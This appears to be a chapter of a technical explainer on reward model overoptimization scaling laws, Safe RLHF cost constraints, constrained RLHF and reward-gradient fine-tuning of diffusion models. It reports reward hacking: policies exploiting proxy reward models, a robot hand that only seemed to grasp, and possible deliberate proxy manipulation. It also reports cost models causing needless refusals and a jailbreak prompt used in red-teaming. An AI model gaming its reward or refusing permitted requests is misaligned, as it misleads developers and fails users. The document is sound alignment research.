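Fitting a law to curves like this takes many points, and the differences in quality between neighbouring policies are small, so human judging would have been too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a reward model in place of human judges.

The researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold reward model and its scores the gold reward. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy, trained to imitate InstructGPT's human-written demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions. The gold model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold reward. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest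 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance. They then optimised the policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold reward changed during optimisation.

They shifted all the scores so that the policy's average before optimisation was 0, and scaled the gold rewards to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

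Measuring best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$ could still take a huge number of samples. OpenAI's explainer *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a shortcut that draws one large pool of $N$ answers, ranks them by proxy score, and works out how often each would win if $n$ of them were picked at random. The answer ranked $k$ from the bottom wins in $\binom{k-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible selections, and the estimate weights its gold reward by that fraction. In a pool of four with $n = 2$, there are six pairs. The top answer wins three of them, the second wins two and the third wins one, so their weights are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same pool can be used for every $n$ up to $N$.

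### How far best-of-n moves a policy

To put best-of-n and reinforcement learning on one scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far each had moved the policy, in nats. For best-of-n they used a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that the proxy scores lower than a given answer. A single random draw is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a $u$ below $t$ only if all $n$ draws do, which has probability $t^n$, so the winner's $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$. This density is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at $u$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor for the winner, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. The winner's average $\log u$ is $-1/n$, so the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

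With best-of-n, four draws move the policy 0.64 nats, 1,000 draws move it 5.9 nats and 60,000 draws move it 10 nats. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws, so the method can apply only limited optimisation.

The calculation assumes that no answer turns up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives an upper bound. Their counterexample to the formula being exact is a policy that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the critic prefers 1. However large $n$ is, best-of-$n$ can at most make the policy output 1 every time, which moves it $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The gap is smaller for the chatbot with three possible answers (a good one, a flattering one and a poor one), which best-of-4 moves 0.51 nats, where the formula gives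 0.64.

For long answers the error is usually negligible. If no single answer has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the distance by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.002 nats for 1,000 draws and a $\delta$ of one in a billion. But a two-word answer to a riddle can come up several times in 1,000 draws, so the formula may overstate the distance more on such prompts.

### Two laws and their peaks

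Gao and colleagues wrote their laws in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For small changes to a policy, doubling the change roughly quadruples the KL divergence, so the square root is closer to an ordinary distance. If $R$ is the gain in gold reward, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method and each proxy. In both laws $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly further optimisation works against it.

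Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and has a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. (A caption in the paper's appendix labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and has a height of $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The gain then falls much more slowly, reaching zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

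The paper plots the fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but doesn't list them, so the table below uses made-up values that give curves of the right general shape. These are $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.12$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha = 0.33$ and $\beta = 0.11$ for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | d | Draws needed for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
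| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 150 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1,400 | 0.75 (peak) | 0.57 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 5 | 200 billion | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | – | – | 0.81 (peak) |

With these numbers, best-of-n would need 200 billion draws per question to lose everything it had gained. In practice, sampling takes too much compute to get anywhere near that many. Reinforcement learning isn't limited in this way, because each training step builds on the previous one.

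The evidence for the best-of-n law is unusually good. The team chose its form using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment at $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new results accurately. The evidence for the reinforcement-learning law is weaker because the researchers chose its form after seeing the data, although curves fitted to short distances extended well to longer ones. This law must also be wrong very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ removed the infinite slope but made predictions at long distances substantially worse.

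The proxy reward was harder to predict. It rose roughly in proportion to $d$, but no simple formula fit it well. This is awkward for developers, who usually see only the proxy reward during training.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and it also reached a higher KL before quality fell. Without a penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more similar, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold and then reached a higher peak. This agrees with the human judgements of summaries from 2020. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without any further optimisation.

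### Larger critics, more labels and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher peaks. Between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, the coefficients changed smoothly, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in proxy size. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fit all sizes, and only $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew.

The reinforcement-learning peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, so a small fall in $\beta$ changes it a lot. In the made-up example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.11 to 0.10 raises the peak gain from 0.81 to 1.00 and moves the peak from 55 nats to almost 100. For the same reason, a modest error in the fitted $\beta$ causes a large error in the predicted distance to a particular run's peak.

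More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. The Bradley–Terry loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same 2,000, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000, compared with 0.693 for a proxy that always gave even odds. The gold reward after optimisation followed the same pattern.

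Larger proxies improved faster once past the threshold but did not reach it much earlier. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so the threshold may be peculiar to this experiment. There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-back comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this is right, a quick check of that loss before optimisation would give some warning of how soon over-optimisation will set in.

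A 6-billion-parameter policy did not find the proxy's errors sooner than a 1.2-billion one. It started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical. The result was similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are tiny by 2026 standards. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its proxy could break the laws.

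They also used the reinforcement-learning law to estimate the value of collecting fresh labels. Suppose training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new proxy for each round, and suppose that the coefficients stay the same and distances add up. Each round then gains $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

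The extra gain is $\beta d\log k$. With the made-up coefficients, four rounds would add 1.13 at the old peak distance, more than doubling the gain there. The team did not test this extrapolation, and it must fail for very short rounds, where the law fails. But it suggests why relabelling during training helped the Atari agents so much, and why the first few rounds should add more than later ones.

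### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Nearly all of these reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. The team had compared several penalty weights, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found no benefit. When it plotted gold reward against distance from the starting policy, the curves for the different weights coincided. A heavier penalty made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but an unpenalised policy had the same gold reward at that distance, so stopping the unpenalised run early would have given the same result.

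At any given distance, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no more gold reward, so the gap between the two was wider. In an online discussion of the paper, Leo Gao guessed that this happens because penalised runs take many more steps to cover the same distance, and the additional steps "do something weird". He also said the team was less confident in the early-stopping result than in the others. It had appeared in other environments too, but it was sensitive to the training settings.

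PPO itself limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues observed that this limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, but they did not know why.

Newer experiments count against the idea that a penalty can only act as early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. At regular intervals they replaced the reference policy with the current policy, so that the penalty applied only to movement since the last reset. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, resetting gave a higher gold reward than every fixed penalty weight they tried. In theory, the best policy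 after $i$ resets is the same as the best policy under a single penalty of $\beta/i$, so some weaker fixed penalty should have done just as well if the penalty only determined where on a common curve a run ends.

The same team also trained chat models with early stopping in every run, which tests more directly whether a penalty helps beyond the effect of stopping early. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, compared the models' answers with reference answers.

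| Policy size | Win rate, no penalty | Win rate, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 44.2% | 52.8% |

The comparison favours the penalty a little, because the team searched for the best penalty strength at each size while the unpenalised runs had nothing to tune, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of eight points. The training algorithm may explain some of the disagreement with the 2022 result. Ackermann and colleagues used a simpler policy gradient, with one update per batch of answers, which lacks PPO's built-in restraint, so an explicit penalty would have more effect. Either way, the early-stopping result seems to depend on the training set-up.

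### How much a given number of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found tidy trends for the size of the proxy, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. That left a practical question open: if a developer has $M$ comparisons, how far is it worth moving the policy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give an answer in which the achievable gain grows like

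$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget, the largest distance in nats that the policy may move.

They derive it from a deliberately simple model. There is a large pool of possible answers, and the true quality of each is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. The starting policy chooses among relevant answers without regard to quality. The optimised policy may use $M$ comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come up. Its average gain is then at most

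$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof sets two separate ceilings, and the lower one applies.

The ceiling that distance places on the gain follows from a general inequality. For any quantity $f$, the average of $f$ under the new policy is at most the KL divergence $K$ plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the old policy. Let $f$ be $t$ times an answer's quality above the old policy's mean, for any positive $t$. Quality under the old policy follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ shows that the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. This bound is smallest when $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

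The data sets a ceiling because it covers a limited number of answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy has no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. It can therefore do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ answers. The expected maximum of $N$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$, and here $N$ is about $2pM$.

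With 300,000 comparisons, the two ceilings meet at 13.3 nats if all of them are relevant to the prompt and at 8.7 nats if only 1% are. Beyond the point where they meet, the policy has used all the information in the comparisons, so moving further cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful distance by only 2.3 nats.

A real procedure can come close to this bound. Use all the comparisons on about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, comparing every pair, and choose the highest-ranked relevant answer from the resulting complete ranking. Cutting the number of candidates to its square root halves the logarithm, so when the number of comparisons is large, the gain falls short of the bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt 2$. The same rate holds when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

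This theory accounts for the early rise that Gao and colleagues measured, in which quality grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$, but not for the later fall. A ceiling on what the best policy could achieve within a budget can level off as the budget grows, but it can't decline. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy equals the exact expected quality given the comparisons, so optimising harder never hurts on average. A trained reward model has no such guarantee. The 2026 law therefore shows where the gains run out, while the 2022 laws describe how quality falls with further optimisation.

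### Testing the law from 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the part of their law about dataset size, Aouad and colleagues used a much larger stand-in for people, a reward model with 70 billion parameters. It labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to a public chatbot-comparison site. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied the number of labelled pairs, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 by increasing the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so larger datasets also covered more topics.

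For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers from one fixed policy. They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n and by reweighting the 8,192 answers in proportion to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For every proxy, they found the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold reward, and asked which function of $M$ best described how that peak reward grew. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that each function explains, for four of the ten combinations they ran.

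| Proxy and method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean labels, best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels, best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, clean labels, reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ is clearly ruled out. It is much less clear whether $\sqrt{\log M}$ or $\log M$ fits better. For the smallest proxy the two fit equally well statistically, and $\log M$ did slightly better when the labels were noisy (a third of them differed from the gold model's ranking). For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did better in the tests.

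The data were unlikely to separate the fits more sharply, because the square-root curve is nearly straight over the range tested. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, $\log M$ goes from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root from 2.5 to 3.6, and the curve departs from a straight line by only about 4% of its total rise. Each fit also had two adjustable constants and ten proxies to match. The case for the square root rests more on the proof than on the fits, and the proof assumes that rewards follow a bell curve, which the gold model's scores did only loosely.

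The practical consequence is nearly the same under either formula. After the first few tens of thousands of comparisons, more labels of the same kind improve quality slowly. Going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons accounts for about a tenth of the whole rise seen between 600 and 300,000, yet it requires as many new labels as everything before it. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ requires raising $M$ to its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

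The theory and the experiment cover only comparisons collected in advance from a fixed policy. Labels for the policy's current outputs, collected during training, could be more useful.

### The gap between the gold model and people

These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but they cannot measure how far the gold model departs from people. In the same online discussion, leogao listed the usual sources of error: unfamiliar outputs, an imperfect fit to the labels, and labels that misstate what people want. The experiments can measure the first two because they treat the gold model's labels as correct, which excludes the third. For example, a gold model given the same camera view would have awarded a perfect score to the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

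The proxies may also share faults with the gold model. In the 2022 experiments, the proxies and the gold model all used the GPT-3 architecture, so an error they shared would not appear as over-optimisation. In the conference version, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) add that their method gives only a lower bound on over-optimisation, and that it probably underestimates it more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Some of the apparent advantage of large proxies could therefore come from their similarity to the gold model. The 2026 study reduces this problem because its gold model and proxies come from different developers' model families, but it still contains no human preferences.

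It also doesn't train a policy. Choosing among 8,192 answers, or reweighting them, can move a policy at most 9 nats and can't produce an answer that the fixed policy didn't write. The over-optimised summaries of 2020 came from policies up to 250 nats away, and it isn't known whether the new law holds that far out.

An example in the appendix of the 2022 paper shows how a gold model can differ from a person. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 draws, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a confused description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it was an answer about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge".

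## Safe RLHF: a learned cost used as a limit

A reward model combines everything its raters care about into one number, so an answer's usefulness can offset its harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organised. A rater who must pick the better answer overall has to decide how much harm to accept for a given amount of help.

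Adding up the scores of separate critics also lets helpfulness outweigh safety. With Han and colleagues' weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a total of 0.63. A safe answer that offers an alternative, scoring 0.4 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, gets 0.58.

Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, instead trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping the harm score from a learned cost model below a threshold.

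### Separate labels and a cost with a zero

Labellers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and marked it safe only if none applied. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when asked for a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall-preference labels.

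The reward model learned from the helpfulness choices with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The cost model's loss has three terms:

$$-\log\sigma\big(c(x,y_w)-c(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,c(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,c(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $c$ is the cost, $y_w$ is the more harmful of the two answers, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labelled harmful and $-1$ for one labelled safe. Like any Bradley–Terry loss, the first term does not determine the zero point. The other two terms do, because they are small only when harmful answers have positive costs and safe answers have negative ones.

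Suppose the cost model gives 1.5 to a harmful answer and 0.5 to a safe one. The order is right, and the first term of the loss is 0.31. The harmful answer's label adds 0.20, but the safe answer's label adds 0.97, because a safe answer's cost should be below zero. The next training step lowers the safe answer's cost about twice as much as it raises the harmful one's.

### How the multiplier changes the weight of the cost

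Ideally, no answer to any prompt would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau.$$

The limit $\tau$ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a margin of safety.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit. The policy then maximises

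$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-\tau\big),$$

and the price changes during training. If $\bar c$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size, the update is

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda(\bar c-\tau).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while the average cost is below it. The table shows five updates with invented average costs, using the settings from the third round ($\tau=-3$, $\alpha=0.04$ and a starting $\lambda$ of 1).

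| Update | Average cost | Above the limit by | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.38 | 1.72 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 4 | −6 | −3 | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| 5 | −7 | −4 | 1.40 | 1.12 |

A detailed but harmful answer might have a reward of 6 and a cost of 3, and a safer one a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Without the constant $\lambda\tau$, their totals are $6-3\lambda$ and $2+\lambda$, which are equal at $\lambda=1$. At $\lambda=0.5$ the harmful answer scores higher, by 4.5 to 2.5, and at $\lambda=1.72$ the safer one does, by 3.72 to 0.84. Helpfulness can therefore still outweigh harm at any given value of $\lambda$, but $\lambda$ keeps rising until the average cost meets the limit.

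A multiplier that has fallen very low recovers slowly, because the change in $\ln\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$. The excess of 8 that raised $\lambda$ by 38% in the first row would raise it by only 3% from a starting value of 0.1.

Dai and colleagues compared this method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, used as the judge, still rated Safe RLHF's answers higher. With a KL penalty, however, the best policy under a limit is also the best for one particular fixed weight, so a finer search might have closed some of the gap. In practice, the multiplier helps because developers can choose a limit on a scale with a meaningful zero and let training find the weight.

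### Three rounds of training

The team started from Alpaca-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and trained three successors called Beaver-v1, v2 and v3. In each round, labellers rated new answers, and the team retrained both critics before training the policy with PPO. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that worked to the data. For example, they could get Beaver-v1 to judge government officials by race if they asked for a Python program that did so.

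On the team's evaluation prompts, labellers marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When people compared answers directly, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would beat Alpaca about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. When GPT-4 judged the answers, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

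These were strong results for 2023, but they came from a small model, in single-turn conversations, with prompts that the team had largely chosen itself. The cost model's accuracy in classifying test answers as safe or unsafe also fell, from 95.6% in the first round to about 85% in the next two, possibly because the prompts from the attacks were harder to judge.

Researchers still use the project's critics. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy of only 70 million parameters using reward and cost signals from the released Beaver models.

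### Answers that are safe on average

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers make up for harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. If a safe answer has a cost of −10 and a harmful one has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0. A stricter limit of −3 has the same weakness, because it is still met when 95% of answers have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of 16.

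Their remedy is to count every negative cost as zero. In the first example, the −10 becomes 0 and the 5 is still penalised. The penalty's weight never falls during training, but it is capped. They compared the resulting policy with a released Safe RLHF model, both built on Alpaca-7B.

| Model | Average cost | Answers with a cost of 0 or less | Answers GPT-4 judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
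| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Peng and colleagues | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |

Safe RLHF's average cost was far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers had positive costs. GPT-4 judged almost half of its answers unsafe, but on a largely different set of prompts, so the gap between the last two columns doesn't directly measure the cost model's errors. Still, both policies were trained to lower a Beaver cost model's score, and GPT-4, an independent judge, found them much less safe than that score suggested. When both methods started from Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 judged 45.9% of Safe RLHF's answers safe, compared with 68.6% of the new method's.

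*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole cost distributions instead of averages. It sorts the costs of the new and starting policies and compares them percentile by percentile. The total improvement must reach a required level, and developers can give extra weight to the highest costs. The resulting model was more harmless than Safe RLHF's, including on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests, and remained competitive in helpfulness. But the total counts only the percentiles that improved, so a policy could in principle meet the requirement through large gains on ordinary answers even if its worst 1% became more harmful.

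Another option is to train directly on the worst outcomes, as in *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025).

Training aims to keep the average cost within the limit, but it may not succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) states that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of how likely the finished model is to meet the limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two related algorithms converge, under a different formulation that needs no fitted reward model.

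### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to the predicted cost. A learned cost can repeat its raters' mistakes and fail on unfamiliar text, unlike the hard-wired costs in the architecture the computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed for autonomous agents. Optimisation makes this worse, because a policy can meet the limit by producing harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

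The cost model can also make the opposite error and mark safe answers as unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless answers. For instance, it flagged a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Out of 1,000 answers by a Safe RLHF policy, experts confirmed that at least 714 were safe, but the cost model passed only 94. Such errors keep the multiplier too high and push the policy towards needless refusals.

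This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 90% of answers that passed in the test by Peng and colleagues. The prompts were different, and sensitivity to keywords may explain part of the gap. The gap could also arise if the cost model ranks answers well but its zero, the threshold between safe and unsafe, is in the wrong place.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the errors to the loss. They argue that because five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, the comparisons can push a safe answer's cost above zero just because the other answers are safer. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so each label counts four times. Suppose all five answers are safe and the most harmful of them has a cost of zero or more. In each comparison, the ranking then raises that answer's cost with a strength of at most 1/2,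 while its safety label lowers the cost with a strength of at least 1/2. If the costs could vary freely, this answer's cost would settle below zero. The argument therefore doesn't explain the published model's errors, though a neural network can make them for other reasons.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. People preferred the resulting policy to Safe RLHF's in 59% of comparisons for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, counting ties as half. Dai and colleagues had found a classifier much less effective than their combined loss. The newer result doesn't settle whether a classifier is less effective, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed penalty, and either change could have helped. Their penalty still applies only to the average cost.

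*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. The dangerous answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 now gets 0, and the safe alternative gets 0.4. Safety can't exceed 1, so extreme caution on one prompt can't add reward that offsets harm on another. An answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a fully safe one. For example, a helpfulness of 0.9 with a safety of 0.6 gives 0.54, while a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.5 gets 0.5.

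In a controlled comparison with training on refusals, this method made answers safer when a request could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Safety on openly malicious requests stayed about the same, and helpfulness rose. The result again depends on the safety scores being accurate.

### Limits on the rewards themselves

Safe RLHF limits the cost but not the reward, so the policy can still over-optimise its reward model. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) limit the rewards instead. They train the policy to reach and stay at the "proxy point", the reward beyond which further increases lower true quality.

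They tested the idea by having GPT-2 continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched the reply a person had given. The other was 1 if the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. To find the proxy points, they trained policies on one reward at a time without a KL penalty and regularly measured quality with a separate evaluation score. Quality rose and then fell as each reward increased.

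The two rewards are correlated, so the best value of one depends on the value of the other. The team therefore fitted a surface to the measurements, with the two rewards as coordinates and quality as height, and used its highest point to set the limits. These limits worked better than limits found for each reward separately.

The most successful method kept the policy as close as possible to its starting point while holding each average reward at its limit $\theta_i$:

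$$\min_\pi\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_i]=\theta_i\ \text{ for each reward } i.$$

Each reward has its own multiplier, which can become negative, so training pushes a reward back down if it overshoots its limit. This method scored better in evaluation than ordinary PPO with tuned fixed weights, and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the limits 10% too low or too high gave worse results. Another variant, which maximised the combined rewards under a ceiling on each, was unstable, and its multipliers swung back and forth during training. The theory guarantees only that the average over training settles, so the final policy may come from the middle of a swing.

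Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. Another version used much less computation by searching for them within one longer run. It trained the policy to meet several pairs of limits, measured quality at each, and repeatedly replaced the worst pair with a more promising one. However, some searches stopped at a lower peak in quality.

The evaluation score was an average of six automatic measures of wording and variety. The team chose it because it fell when either reward rose too high, not as a model of human preferences. The experiment therefore supports the method of control but gives little evidence of where the proxy points lie for human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model built from a language model, and found the proxy point by plotting its scores against those of a gold model.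 To find the point for human preferences, developers would have to pause training periodically and collect new ratings.

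## Image generators trained on the gradient of a preference model

Images consist of continuous numbers, so developers can train image generators with reward gradients, which are hard to use on text. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of this method, called DRaFT.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

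A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. To train the model, developers add noise to real pictures, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. If $x_0$ is the clean picture and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy picture at step $t$ is $x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the amounts of picture and noise.

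To generate a picture for a prompt $c$, the model repeats two calculations:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)}{\alpha_t}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\hat x_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t).$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts the noise in the current picture. Subtracting that noise and rescaling gives an estimate of the finished picture, $\hat x_0$. The model then mixes a smaller share of the predicted noise back in, so the next step starts from a slightly cleaner picture. Suppose one number in the current picture is 0.9, the weights are $\alpha = 0.6$ on the finished picture and $\sigma = 0.8$ on the noise, and the network predicts noise of 0.75. The estimate is $(0.9 - 0.8 \times 0.75)/0.6 = 0.5$. If the next weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the number becomes $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.85$.

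Clark and colleagues used 50 such steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that removes noise from a compressed version of the picture and then decodes the result into pixels. This sampler adds no randomness after the start, and each step is differentiable, as is the decoder. For a given prompt and starting noise, the finished picture is therefore a differentiable function of the network's weights.

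### Four critics and their labels

The LAION aesthetic predictor rates pictures from 1 to 10. It is a small network on top of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and was trained on several sets of human labels. Its only input is the picture, so a beautiful landscape can get a high score even when the prompt was for a dog.

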